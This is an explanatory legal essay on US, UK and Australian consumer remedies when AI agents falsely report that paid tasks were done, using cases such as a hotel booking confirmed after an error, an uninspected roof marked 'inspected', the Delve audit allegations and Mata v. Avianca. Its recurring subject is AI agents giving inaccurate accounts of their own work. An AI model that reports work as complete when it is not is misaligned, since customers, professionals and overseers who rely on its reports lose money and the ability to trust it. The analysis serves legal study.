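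JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America both settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the CFPB's pages on the two cases show that it has since terminated both orders. Because the banks kept billing for years, their cases are more like a subscription in which the agent cannot work at all than an agent that fails at one errand in a hundred. Suppose a customer pays $10 a month for an agent to watch her flight prices every day, but the airline has blocked the agent since March. If the vendor keeps charging her, it is doing almost exactly what the banks did. The CFPB required Chase to stop billing people who were not receiving the promised benefits, and the vendor could do the same by suspending the fee whenever the agent loses access.

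The FTC would find it harder than the CFPB did to obtain refunds because the AMG decision limited its powers.

### Service standards in the UK and Australia

Under section 49 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader's contract to provide a service to a consumer requires the trader to use reasonable care and skill. This standard covers how the trader works and does not guarantee a result. A platform that searches the register properly but finds an entry the authorities forgot to update has probably met the standard, while one that never opens the register has breached both the standard and its basic promise to do the check.

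Under section 50, anything the trader says or writes to the consumer about the service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to enter the contract, or when making a later decision about the service. An advertisement that reads "We search the register for every electrician" can bind the platform. The message "Your room is booked" arguably can too, if the traveller relied on it when she decided not to cancel. If there was no room, the site would then be in breach of contract even if it had been careful.

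The customer's first remedy is usually repeat performance, in which the trader does the work again at its own expense. If that is impossible, or the trader does not do it within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the customer, she can claim a price reduction of up to the full price. Starting with repeat performance suits some failures better than others. A platform can still search the register late, and a homeowner who has not yet hired the electrician has lost very little. Nobody can repeat a hotel booking for a night that has passed. The couple who bought a house relying on a false inspection report would get little from a second inspection or a refund of the fee, and would need damages for the defects. The Act still allows ordinary claims for damages, but a customer cannot recover twice for the same loss.

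Section 36 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits a business from accepting payment if it does not intend to supply the service, or intends to supply something materially different. An unintended software failure would not breach that part. The section also prohibits accepting payment when the business knows, or ought to know, of reasonable grounds for believing that it will not be able to supply the service on time. A travel site that keeps charging for small-hotel bookings after its agent has failed at every one for a month would risk breaching this second prohibition.

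Section 36 also requires any business that accepts payment to supply all of the services within the agreed period or, if there is none, within a reasonable time. This requirement applies regardless of what the business intended or knew. A business has a defence if the failure was due to another person or to a cause beyond its control, and it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The travel site could blame the hotel's system for the failed reservation, but it would also have to explain why it kept the money without checking for a booking number.

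Australian customers also have guarantees that the seller will use due care and skill (section 60) and that the service will be reasonably fit for a purpose the customer has made known (section 61). Section 61 extends to a result she has said she wants, unless she did not rely on the seller's skill or it was unreasonable to do so. The service must be of a kind that could reasonably be expected to achieve that result, but the seller does not have to guarantee that it will. People nearly always tell an AI agent what result they want, and an instruction such as "Book me a double room in Hobart on Friday" would seem to make the result known. For a major failure, the customer can cancel and get a refund, and can also claim reasonably foreseeable losses.

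These guarantees cover most services costing up to A$100,000, so a small business that buys a licence check could use them, just as a household could.

### Access to a tool or a finished errand

All these rules depend on what the customer bought. The vendor of a $30-a-month assistant may argue that the customer paid to use software, much as a gym member pays to use the equipment. On this view, the vendor supplied everything it sold because the software was running all month, and a failed booking is only a disappointing result.

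Bank of America's debt product gave customers a right to ask for relief if something went wrong, and a customer who kept her job for five years had that right throughout. Credit monitoring, by contrast, was work that the bank's vendors had to do, and the CFPB treated the monthly fee as payment for that work. Neither bank could keep the money just because its customers had been members.

The wording of an offer usually shows what the customer is buying. "$30 a month for access to our travel assistant" is fairly clearly an offer of access, so the fee is probably due even in a month when the customer asks for nothing. "$5 for each confirmed booking" is an offer of a result, so no fee is due without a booking. "$30 a month and we book your hotels" falls in between. The customer is paying for the agent to try to book a hotel whenever she asks, but not for a guarantee that every hotel will have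 a room. The vendor has done its job if the agent tries three hotels, finds them full and tells her, but not if the agent gets an error message and writes "Your room is booked."

Some vendors might sell credits instead. On a $30 plan with 100 credits, a failed booking that used eight of them would cost the customer $2.40. She would have a good argument for getting the credits back, since the vendor has put a price on the task.

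A vendor may advertise results on its home page but say in its terms that it sells only access to the product. This is risky in the UK, because section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 can make statements on the home page part of the contract. Even if the vendor sells only access, the Act requires an assistant that counts as digital content to be of satisfactory quality and to match its description. Software that regularly invents bookings might fail both requirements.

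The access argument also applies only to the subscription fee. If the vendor charges the customer another $400 for a hotel room, that payment cannot reasonably be called a fee for using software.

### Disputing the charge

For most people, the quickest way to recover the price is through their card issuer. In the United States, the federal Regulation Z gives credit card customers a right to dispute billing errors. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* explains that these include charges for services "not delivered to the consumer" as agreed. The issuer must receive the customer's written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The customer does not have to complain to the seller first. The issuer then has two complete billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not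 report her as delinquent for doing so.

If a customer reports that she never received a service, the card issuer may not reject her claim unless it conducts a reasonable investigation and determines that the seller delivered the service as agreed. If the investigation is inconclusive, the issuer should therefore decide against the seller.

The deadline is less favorable, especially for travel. Suppose a traveller pays for a room on 3 March for a stay on 20 June, and her card statement goes out on 31 March. Her 60 days end on 30 May, three weeks before she arrives and learns that she has no room. She loses the right to dispute the charge under this rule because the false confirmation gave her no reason to act in time.

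She may have a second right under Regulation Z, which lets a cardholder make most of the claims against the card issuer that she could make against the seller. According to the CFPB, this applies only to purchases of more than $50, made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and only after she has tried in good faith to settle with the seller. The $25 licence check is therefore too small to qualify. For larger online purchases, where the purchase took place depends on state law. She can claim no more than she still owes on the purchase, so someone who pays her card bill in full each month will usually have nothing left to claim.

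The traveller's rights also depend on how she paid. *Disputed Territory* (2020), a guide from the credit union trade body NAFCU, notes that the equivalent federal rule for debit cards does not let customers recover money for undelivered services. Prepaid balances cause a similar problem. If the traveller uses her credit card to put $500 into an assistant's wallet, and the agent spends $400 of it on a room a week later, her right to dispute non-delivery under Regulation Z does not cover the room, because the card paid for the balance, which she received. Vendors that give their agents wallets may unintentionally weaken their customers' rights.

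Card networks have their own dispute rules, which also cover debit cards and often start the time limit on the date the customer expected the service. That would help the traveller in June. According to Quavo's *Services Not Provided or Merchandise Not Received 13.1*, Visa's rules let an issuer open a dispute if the customer took part in the transaction but the merchant was unwilling or unable to provide the service. Mastercard has a similar category, which according to Quavo's *Goods or Services Not Provided* covers trips arranged through an online travel agency that has since gone out of business. This could matter to customers of a travel start-up.

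### When the agent's message says the job was done

In a dispute over services not provided, Visa tells merchants to document that the customer received the service as agreed. A travel site will naturally submit its agent's message, "Your room is booked," with the confirmation number, but this proves only that the agent wrote the message. The traveller can respond without the agent's execution log by providing a statement from the hotel that it had no reservation under her name or the confirmation number, and a receipt for another room on the same night.

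A hotel can confirm whether a booking was made, but the homeowner has no third party who can confirm whether the licence search took place. Her best course is to demand a dated record of the search from the platform, then send the card issuer the reply or tell it that the platform didn't respond. If the platform can't produce a record, the issuer should have trouble concluding that the platform delivered the service. But someone handling a $25 dispute may well accept the message "Licence verified" as proof of delivery and close the file.

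The vendor will object that the couple with the inspection report received a report and just think it is a poor one. Regulation Z does not cover disputes over the quality of a service that the customer has accepted. The couple should reply that they bought an inspection and got only a document. Under the regulation, a service that differs from the one agreed counts as not delivered. The inspector can confirm in writing that he never visited.

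Merchants have some reason to be suspicious of these complaints. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that customers who merely dislike what an agent bought may claim it was not delivered, and that the merchant bears the loss in practice. A customer with a real complaint should therefore describe it precisely, for example by saying "The hotel had no reservation for me" rather than "the AI messed up my trip."

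The card networks are still working out how to treat purchases by AI agents. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, published by Chargeflow, which sells dispute software, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider but set no separate procedure for disputes about agents. A cardholder who is responsible for an agent's purchase should still be able to claim that the merchant supplied nothing. *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*, a press release from another company in the disputes business, published by Financial IT, reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. It is unclear whether an "erroneous purchase" would include a room that the agent paid for but never reserved.

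The consumer organisation Which? says that fully autonomous agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale. A British customer will therefore usually have approved the payment herself, which leaves less room to argue over whether she authorised it. She still has to show that the service was never performed.

### A missing room and three sums of money

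Suppose a traveller in the United States pays $30 a month for an assistant advertised with the words "We book your hotels." Two weeks before a trip, she asks it to book a room for one night. The vendor charges her credit card $400, the hotel's system returns an error, and the agent writes "Your room is booked." The hotel never receives any money. At eleven at night she learns that she has no reservation, and she pays $650 for the cheapest comparable room nearby, $250 more than she had planned.

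In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes an agent that loses $10,000 in a botched currency trade, and writes that nobody currently has to pay the customer back. The traveller has a better chance of recovering money, although the chance varies among the three sums.

| Sum | Who owes it | Best route | Main proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 for the room | The vendor, which took the payment | Card dispute | The hotel's statement that it had no reservation |
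| $250 extra for the replacement | The vendor, for breaking its promise to book | Small-claims suit | The false confirmation, the $650 receipt and other hotels' prices that night |
| $30 monthly fee | The vendor, if the fee bought booking work | Refund request, then a card dispute | The advertisement and a record of the month's other errands |

The $400 is the easiest to recover. The vendor charged for a room it did not supply, and the traveller found out early enough to meet the 60-day deadline. If the hotel had received the money, she would dispute the hotel's charge, but her claim for the extra $250 would still be against the vendor. She can keep only one refund. Visa reported in 2021 that more travellers were getting their money back from both the travel agent and the travel company, and Regulation Z lets an issuer reverse its own credit if the merchant has also refunded the customer.

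A card dispute will not recover the $250, because it reverses a charge and does not compensate for later losses. The traveller would have to sue the vendor or persuade it to pay, and show that she had kept her costs reasonable. If a comparable room had been available across the street for $500, she could probably recover only $100. Morgan Lewis advises companies to specify in their terms whether reimbursement covers only the original price or also replacement lodging and differences in room rates. Some vendors' terms will cover only the original price, and a cap on damages may limit her claim further.

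The traveller's claim to the $30 fee is the least certain. If the assistant successfully booked a train and two restaurants that month, the vendor performed most of the work the fee paid for. A court that awarded her the first two sums would also probably refuse to return the $30, because she would then have had the assistant for free. She has paid $1,080, which is $650 more than the $430 she would have paid for the assistant and the room if everything had gone well, and the first two sums total exactly $650.

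A regulator could seek refunds without doing this sum for each traveller. If the vendor's agent could not reach any hotel for a month, a regulator following the OCC's approach could demand that the vendor refund the full $30 to every subscriber who was paying for hotel bookings, including those who had used the assistant for restaurants. It would be less likely to pursue each traveller's extra costs on the night, because those depend on individual receipts.

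## Inspections, audits and other licensed professional work

The rules on deception and refunds apply equally to a false report of a restaurant booking and a false report of a roof inspection. For some services the law adds further rules, usually because customers can't judge the work themselves and mistakes are expensive. Licensing rules limit who may do the work, duties of care set how well they must do it, and signing rules set what must be true before a professional signs the result.

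A company can break one of these rules and still follow the others. If a state reserves home inspections for licensed inspectors, a software company that sells one without a licence breaks the law even if its report is accurate. A licensed inspector who signs an agent's false report is allowed to do the work but has done it badly.

### Who may inspect a house

Some US states don't require home inspectors to have a licence, but Texas does. Chapter 1102 of its Occupations Code covers people who inspect property for buyers or sellers, and defines an inspection to include a written or oral opinion on the condition of a building's structure, wiring, plumbing or equipment. Only individuals who have trained and passed an examination can get the licence, so an AI agent cannot hold one. A company that sells Texans a report saying "no defects in the wiring" is therefore giving the kind of opinion that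 the state reserves for licensees, even if no person wrote it.

The Texas Real Estate Commission, which licenses inspectors, also sets minimum standards for inspections and prescribes a report form. For each part of the house, the form has boxes for "inspected", "not inspected", "not present" and "deficient". Unlike a template with only "pass" and "fail" boxes, this form lets an agent record unfinished work honestly, though it doesn't prevent the agent from ticking the wrong box.

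California does not license home inspectors. Its Business and Professions Code requires an inspector who holds no related licence, such as an architect's, to use the care of a reasonably prudent home inspector. A vendor in California could therefore sell the $450 report without breaking a licensing rule, and any dispute would be about the quality of the work. The vendor might argue that this duty does not apply to it because the code defines a home inspector as an individual. That argument would help little, since a company that takes money to arrange an inspection can also be liable for ordinary negligence and breach of contract.

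### Register searches and travel bookings

Many errands that people give to AI agents require no licence. Anyone may charge $25 to look up an electrician in a public register. The same is true of reserving a table, comparing prices and most business consulting. A customer who receives a false report about one of these services has no licensing board to complain to and must rely on the general rules.

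Some unlicensed work carries a special duty of care. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile background reports on tenants or job applicants to follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy. A vendor whose agent tells landlords "no evictions found" without searching the court records would have trouble meeting that standard.

Several US states require travel sellers to register, which is less demanding than getting a licence because there is no examination. California's law covers businesses that sell or arrange air or sea travel, alone or with other services. They must register with the attorney general, protect customers' money through a trust account or a bond, and in many cases contribute to a restitution fund. The word "arrange" seems broad enough to cover an AI assistant that books flights. The law generally doesn't cover a hotel room booked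 on its own, so it probably wouldn't apply to the traveller's $600 booking, but it would apply if the assistant booked a flight with the room. Florida's law expressly mentions lodging, so an assistant that books only hotel rooms could need to register there but not in California.

Registration gives the traveller at most a business she can trace and perhaps some money set aside for refunds, and it does not make an agent's confirmation true. European law goes further if she buys a package. Under the EU's 2015 Package Travel Directive and the UK regulations based on it, the organiser is responsible for every travel service in the package, whoever was supposed to supply it. A site that sold a flight and a hotel together would have to deal with the missing room even if the hotel caused the problem.

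### Software that practises law or claims a licence

Legal work is harder to classify because US states define it differently. Most definitions depend on whether someone has applied the law to a particular person's situation. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence, even though software had made the choices for each customer. Customers entered their details, and the software decided which property they could protect from creditors and completed the court forms.

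Texas took a more lenient approach. After a federal court banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer there in 1999, the legislature exempted legal software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption covers only unauthorised practice, so it does not protect a vendor whose agent reports "Your claim has been filed" when it has filed nothing. DoNotPay faced both kinds of complaint, from the State Bar of California over its lack of a licence and from the FTC over its advertising.

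A company can also break the law by letting its software appear to be a licensed professional. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends the state's bans on false health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. A company may not use terms in an AI system's advertising or functions that falsely suggest the system holds a health care licence. The system also may not imply that a licensed person is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments. The state's health licensing boards can enforce the rule, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

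This law would cover a symptom-checking agent that ends its report with "Reviewed by a registered nurse" when no nurse has seen it. This claim is also a false completion report. The law would not cover a false "Reviewed by a certified home inspector" because it applies only to health care, so a home buyer in California would have to rely on the general rules on deception.

State officials began acting on such claims before AB 489 took effect. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. Paxton relied on the state's consumer protection law, so a regulator does not necessarily need a special statute. In the same month, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The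 Illinois law restricts the work itself, so a company cannot comply just by labelling its AI honestly.

### What an auditor must do before signing

Audits have more detailed signing rules than most of these services. A company that stores other businesses' data often has to show them a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls, such as limits on who can open customer files. A Type II report covers how well those controls worked over a period, often several months.

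Dozens of software vendors now help companies gather evidence for these reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) explains that most of them may not give the opinion because they are not accounting firms. Only a certified public accountant (CPA) may give it. Some vendors have built networks of accounting firms and refer their customers to them.

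The professional standards also require accountants to gather evidence before they reach a conclusion. According to the practitioners' guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, the accountant must obtain reasonable assurance that the subject of the examination is free from material misstatement, and express an opinion on it in a written report. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, so an honest accountant can sign a report that turns out to be wrong. But an accountant who adopts a conclusion written before the tests has no basis for it, even if the company's security is excellent.

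The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, has tried to stop software vendors from weakening these checks. In Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), it warns accountants about contracts that let a vendor set the audit fee, impose a deadline without regard to the work needed, or charge the accountant for access to evidence. Accountants should decline the work or withdraw if such an arrangement would prevent them from following the standards. They are also responsible for promotion tied to their services, and may not "outsource" misleading marketing, such as a promise of a "100% pass rate", to a vendor.

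These rules resemble good practice for AI agents in general. An accountant can use software that pulls records directly from a client's systems, which may well give better evidence than screenshots, but the accountant still has to decide what to test and what the results mean.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 these rules became central to a public dispute over Delve, a compliance company founded in San Francisco in 2023. Its home page, *Compliance in days, Security that lasts*, advertises autonomous AI agents that "take screenshots, write reports, and perform validation of your evidence for you." An anonymous author who claimed to work for a Delve client accused the company of faking much of that evidence. The accusations are unproven, and Delve denies the central ones.

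In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email alleging that the company had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed 494 draft SOC 2 reports from the leak and found the same sentence about device security in 493 of them. Some drafts already contained the test procedures, the results and the auditor's conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its company.

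According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II drafts contained the same tests and conclusions. Every one recorded no security incidents, no significant changes in key personnel and no departing customers during the period. Many small companies could truthfully report each of these things. But if 95% of such companies lost no customers in a given audit period, and customer losses were independent across companies, the probability that none of the 259 lost a customer would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. Even at 99%, it would be only about 7%.

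DeepDelver also said that a public page listing a client's security measures was ready before anyone had done any work. The page mentioned a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and data recovery simulations, but by DeepDelver's account the client never did either. The platform supplied ready-made board meeting minutes and a standard set of ten risks. Delve allegedly marked training and security checks as passed for some employees who had completed neither, and supplied the evidence itself.

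### Delve's answer

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims in the December email were false. He wrote that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and assured them that their audit reports remained valid. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, reports that Delve later described the disputed material as standard templates. The company added that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that customers can choose their auditors.

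Delve wrote, "We have never signed an audit report," according to a timeline on the website Infinity Compliance (2026). It compared itself to tax preparation software, which helps people fill in a return but is not their accountant. In early April it said its own investigation had found evidence of a breach by an attacker posing as a customer. It also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Kaushik apologised for shortcomings during the company's rapid growth and promised a new network of auditors, and free repeat audits and penetration tests for every customer.

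Templates are normal in this business and could explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words, but they are a weaker explanation for identical test results. Delve's best reply is that the leaked documents were drafts, so an auditor could have replaced a placeholder conclusion after doing the tests. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply approved what Delve had written. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show who is right, because an auditor who did the tests should have records of them. The offer of free repeat audits doesn't settle the dispute, since a company might make it either to correct bad work or to calm its customers.

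Even if Delve never signed a report, it could be liable for its own statements. The tax software comparison helps Delve against the charge of acting as an auditor without a licence, but it would not help if Delve told outsiders on its web pages that a client had passed a test nobody had run. The FTC took a similar view of TRUSTe's seals when it charged the company over reviews it had skipped.

The affair is also an awkward example of an AI agent's false report, because DeepDelver alleges that the product contained hardly any AI and that clients clicked through forms that people at Delve had filled in beforehand. If that is correct, the case resembles that of Tested Green, which sold certificates to everyone who paid, and Delve could not blame the reports' contents on a hallucination. If AI agents did write the conclusions, the reports would be no more accurate, but it would be harder to show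 that anyone had intended to deceive.

### Who was misled, and who can act

DeepDelver's company would be an imperfect plaintiff. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and that it kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers based on those policies. The company could still complain about the tests it paid for and did not get. The businesses that trusted its security claims have a more sympathetic case, as do the people whose data those businesses handed over.

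According to an April 2026 news story on the website ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, several lawsuits have been filed over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI. One of them also names Delve and a software firm called Berrie AI, and cites the whistleblower's accusations. According to the story, Delve had certified that Berrie met certain industry standards, although Delve says it does not certify anyone.

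The plaintiffs in that suit will have more to prove than a customer with a false booking. They would ordinarily have to show that Delve owed a duty to people it had no contract with, that Berrie's security was deficient, and that a proper audit would have prevented the breach. IANS also points out that a SOC 2 report is only an opinion on particular controls over a limited period, not a guarantee of security.

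The accounting profession has acted against the practice without naming the company. In May 2026, the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work, to look more closely at SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that examining a single file is often not enough. If a firm seems to finish its audits unreasonably fast, the reviewer may need to compare about five reports from different partners. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards because they are not designed for the individual client.

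Comparing multiple reports would be useful for checking AI agents too. Identical moisture readings in 50 inspection reports would look suspicious, even though a single report of "no defects" looks normal. But peer review covers only accounting firms. It can lead to an order for outside review of a firm's work, and state boards of accountancy can discipline the people they license. Neither has the same power over a software vendor, so the vendor's own statements and the general law on deception still matter.

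### Relying on the agent's work

A professional may delegate a task but remains responsible for the result. A surgeon can ask a nurse to count the instruments, and a lawyer can ask an assistant to look up cases. The client is paying partly for the professional's judgment about whom and what to trust, so the professional should not be able to escape blame by pointing to an assistant.

The American Bar Association applied this principle to AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Lawyers must understand the capabilities and limits of the tools they use and check the output as closely as the tool and the task require. Partners and supervisors must set clear rules on AI use for the people they oversee. The opinion is advisory, since state courts and bars regulate lawyers, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

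A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the 15 minutes she spends giving an AI tool the facts for a court filing and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the time the tool saved her. If she charges for reviewing a draft she did not read, she has in effect made a false completion report herself.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. The other lawyer signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge objected that the lawyers had failed to check the cases and then stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed, though he saw nothing improper in using a reliable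 AI tool.

The lawyer who signed relied on research that somebody else had done and that looked complete, much as a letting agency relies on an agent's "Licence verified". But a US lawyer's signature on a federal court filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry. The signature was therefore a statement about his own work, and it was false. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer was not a reasonable inquiry, because the confirmation came from the same source as the error.

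Professionals outside licensed fields face similar expectations. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

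No licence was at stake, because anyone may sell that kind of consultancy. The refund also did not establish a legal rule, since Deloitte and the department settled the matter between them. But it shows that a large customer did not accept a finished-looking document as all it had paid for. A reference implies that somebody consulted the source and found support there, so each invented one was a small false report about the research. The department could negotiate over that with lawyers and a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which gave it much more leverage than the homeowner with a $25 licence check has.

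It is harder to say how much of a fee the customer should get back. If Deloitte's analysis was sound, the department received most of what it wanted, and a partial refund seems reasonable. But a reader would also use the references to check whether the analysis was sound. The answer is simpler for the couple with the inspection report, because without a visit to the house, the report contains no useful analysis.

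### The home inspection with an unlicensed vendor

Suppose a couple are buying a house in Texas for $400,000. They pay a software company $450 for an inspection. The company's AI agent sends a request to a local inspector, who never visits. The agent then writes "Roof: inspected, no defects." After moving in, the couple discover roof damage that was plainly visible from a ladder and will cost $18,000 to repair.

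The company will probably argue that it needed no licence because it sells paperwork, and that it left the inspection to a licensed inspector. That would be fair if the inspector had visited the house and taken responsibility for the report. He did not, so the only opinion on the roof came from the company. The Texas Real Estate Commission could treat giving that opinion as unlicensed inspection work, whatever the agent was meant to do.

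The missing licence does not prove the couple's loss, however. To recover the $18,000, they would have to show that a competent inspection would have revealed the damage and that they would then have negotiated a lower price or bought another house. The first point is fairly easy to prove because the damage was visible from a ladder. If it had been sealed inside a wall, a careful inspector would probably have missed it, since a standard home inspection is visual. The couple could then claim back the $450 but would struggle to recover the cost of repairs.

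In California the couple could make much the same claim for carelessness, but they could not complain that the company lacked a home inspection licence.

### The licensed inspector who signs

Suppose the couple hire a licensed Texas inspector who uses the same company's agent to write his reports. He examines the house's wiring and drains, but heavy rain keeps him off the roof. He uploads his photographs, and the agent fills in "Roof: inspected, no defects." He signs the report without reading it.

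The inspector has broken no licensing rule, because he is entitled to give an opinion on the roof, but he has broken the duty of care and the state's reporting standards, which require him to disclose what he did not inspect. The Commission could reprimand him or suspend or revoke his licence. The software company would need its log to discover that nobody had examined the roof, but the inspector could have known this from memory, so he cannot plausibly argue that the error was undetectable.

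His memory may also affect the damages, since Texas allows a larger award if the business acted "knowingly". The inspector knew that he had not examined the roof, but he could say that he did not know the report claimed otherwise. A court might infer from his signature that he knew, or it might accept that he was merely careless. An inspector who read the line and left it in could not make that argument.

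Texas law may help him, because the state's consumer statute largely exempts claims for damages over professional services that consist essentially of advice, judgment or opinion, and a home inspection arguably fits that description. But the exemption does not cover an express misstatement of a material fact. The couple should therefore base their claim on the word "inspected", which was a false statement of fact, rather than on "no defects", which is arguably an opinion. They could also sue for negligence, which does not depend on the consumer statute.

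The couple are probably better off than they were with the unlicensed vendor. Texas requires its inspectors to carry liability insurance, so there is probably money to pay for the roof, while a small software company may have very little. The inspector could then try to recover some of the cost from the company that sold him the agent. The company would answer that he was the only person who knew the roof had not been examined, and that the form had a box for reporting that.

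## Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

Most AI products carry a much vaguer notice than the inspector's form in Texas, which had a box to mark if nobody had examined the roof. Suppose the travel site's agent writes "Your room is booked" after the hotel's system has returned an error, and small grey text below the message reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." When the traveller complains that she had no room, the site's lawyers point to the grey text.

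A warning like this one tries to change what she believes, whereas an exclusion term tries to limit what the site owes her whatever she believes. The lawyers' argument has three premises:

1. The site told its customers that the agent's messages might be wrong.
2. A reasonable customer who knows this checks a message before relying on it.
3. Checking prevents the message from misleading her.

On this argument, the false confirmation could not mislead anyone acting reasonably, so a deception claim under Section 5 would fail. Disclosures do sometimes prevent deception. If the site had written "The hotel has not accepted this booking" in letters as large as the rest of the message, the traveller would have had little to complain about.

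### A check for $3.50

The leading US decision on accurate small print concerns four related companies that mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access between January 1999 and mid-2000. Most offers contained a check for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. The companies disclosed in small print on the back that anyone who cashed the check was agreeing to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed theirs, and the companies added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to these customers' phone bills. Fewer than 1% of them ever logged on.

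In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a mailing can deceive through its net impression "even though the solicitation also contains truthful disclosures." The net impression is what the whole message, including the fine print, conveys to a reasonable reader. The front of this mailing looked like a small refund, and nothing on it suggested a contract. The court found the case so clear that it upheld a ruling for the FTC made without a trial on whether the mailing was deceptive.

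One of the companies had paid for a survey in which 87.9% of 256 people who read the back of the mailing understood what cashing the check would mean. The Ninth Circuit gave this little weight, because the survey showed only that people can understand small print once it is pointed out to them, not that they would have noticed it themselves. The travel site would make the same mistake if it surveyed customers to prove that they understand "AI can make mistakes." Nearly everyone understands that, but the dispute is about what customers thought had happened to their room.

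The site could fairly object that its grey line is on the same screen as the message, while the companies in Cyberspace.com hid their terms on the back of a check and knew that some customers had misunderstood. Many customers have also seen similar warnings elsewhere. The Massachusetts Attorney General cites a 2026 Pew survey in which one in three Americans under 50 reported using AI chatbots daily. The first premise is therefore stronger for the site than it was for those companies, though people may stop reading a line they see every day.

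The FTC's advice on online disclosures discourages warnings that customers have to look for. A staff paper from the early years of online selling discussed the duty to present required disclosures "clearly and conspicuously". The agency's 2013 guide, *.com Disclosures*, recommends placing a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies, and not putting an integral part of a claim behind a link. In advice on automatically renewing subscriptions, the FTC warns marketers against hiding important information in "mouse print" or behind obscure hyperlinks.

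A site might add that it also warned the traveller when she signed up, but this would probably draw attention to everything else she saw. The law firm Davis+Gilbert says the FTC now applies the net impression test to a customer's whole path through a sale as well as to single advertisements. On the travel site, that path includes the promise "Our agent books your trip for you", which is much more noticeable than a warning on a sign-up page.

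### General warnings and specific claims

A traveller who reads the grey line warning that the AI can make mistakes could take it as a general remark that applies equally to every message the agent sends. In that case, it does not correct the statement "Your room is booked." She could also take it to mean that this particular room may not be booked, in which case the warning contradicts the confirmation on the same screen.

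The FTC's 2013 guide covers the second reading. Under it, a disclosure can qualify or limit a claim but cannot cure a false one, and a disclosure that contradicts a material claim will not stop an advertisement from being deceptive. A note that breakfast costs extra limits what the traveller can expect from her booking, but a warning that she may not have a room contradicts the claim that one was booked. In *Removatron v. FTC* (1989), a case about machines advertised as removing hair permanently, another federal appeals court held that a qualification must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim. Otherwise, it is likely only to confuse readers with contradictory meanings.

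The site's best reply is that nobody is infallible, so any confirmation means "booked, as far as we know." A human travel agent who writes "booked" may also be wrong, but a reader would assume that the agent had at least heard from the hotel. The site had received only an error message from the hotel, so as far as its own records showed, there was no booking.

A general warning makes more sense for a general answer than for a confirmation. If the traveller asks which part of Naples is quietest, she knows the answer is a judgment based on other people's opinions, so it is reasonable to remind her that it may be wrong. A confirmation concerns one event that either happened in the site's own system or did not.

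### Whether a reasonable customer would check

The second premise is partly a prediction about behavior, and the available evidence is against it. The FTC's 2026 proposal cites a figure that over 90% of users do not fact-check AI outputs any further. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces the figure to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. Sayyed objects that it may show reliance, but doesn't show what people expect a system's objectives to be. That is a good objection to the FTC's theory about hidden objectives, but it doesn't help the site's argument, which depends on customers checking the message before relying on it. However, the figure covers all kinds of answers, and people may check a message about a $600 room more carefully than a recipe.

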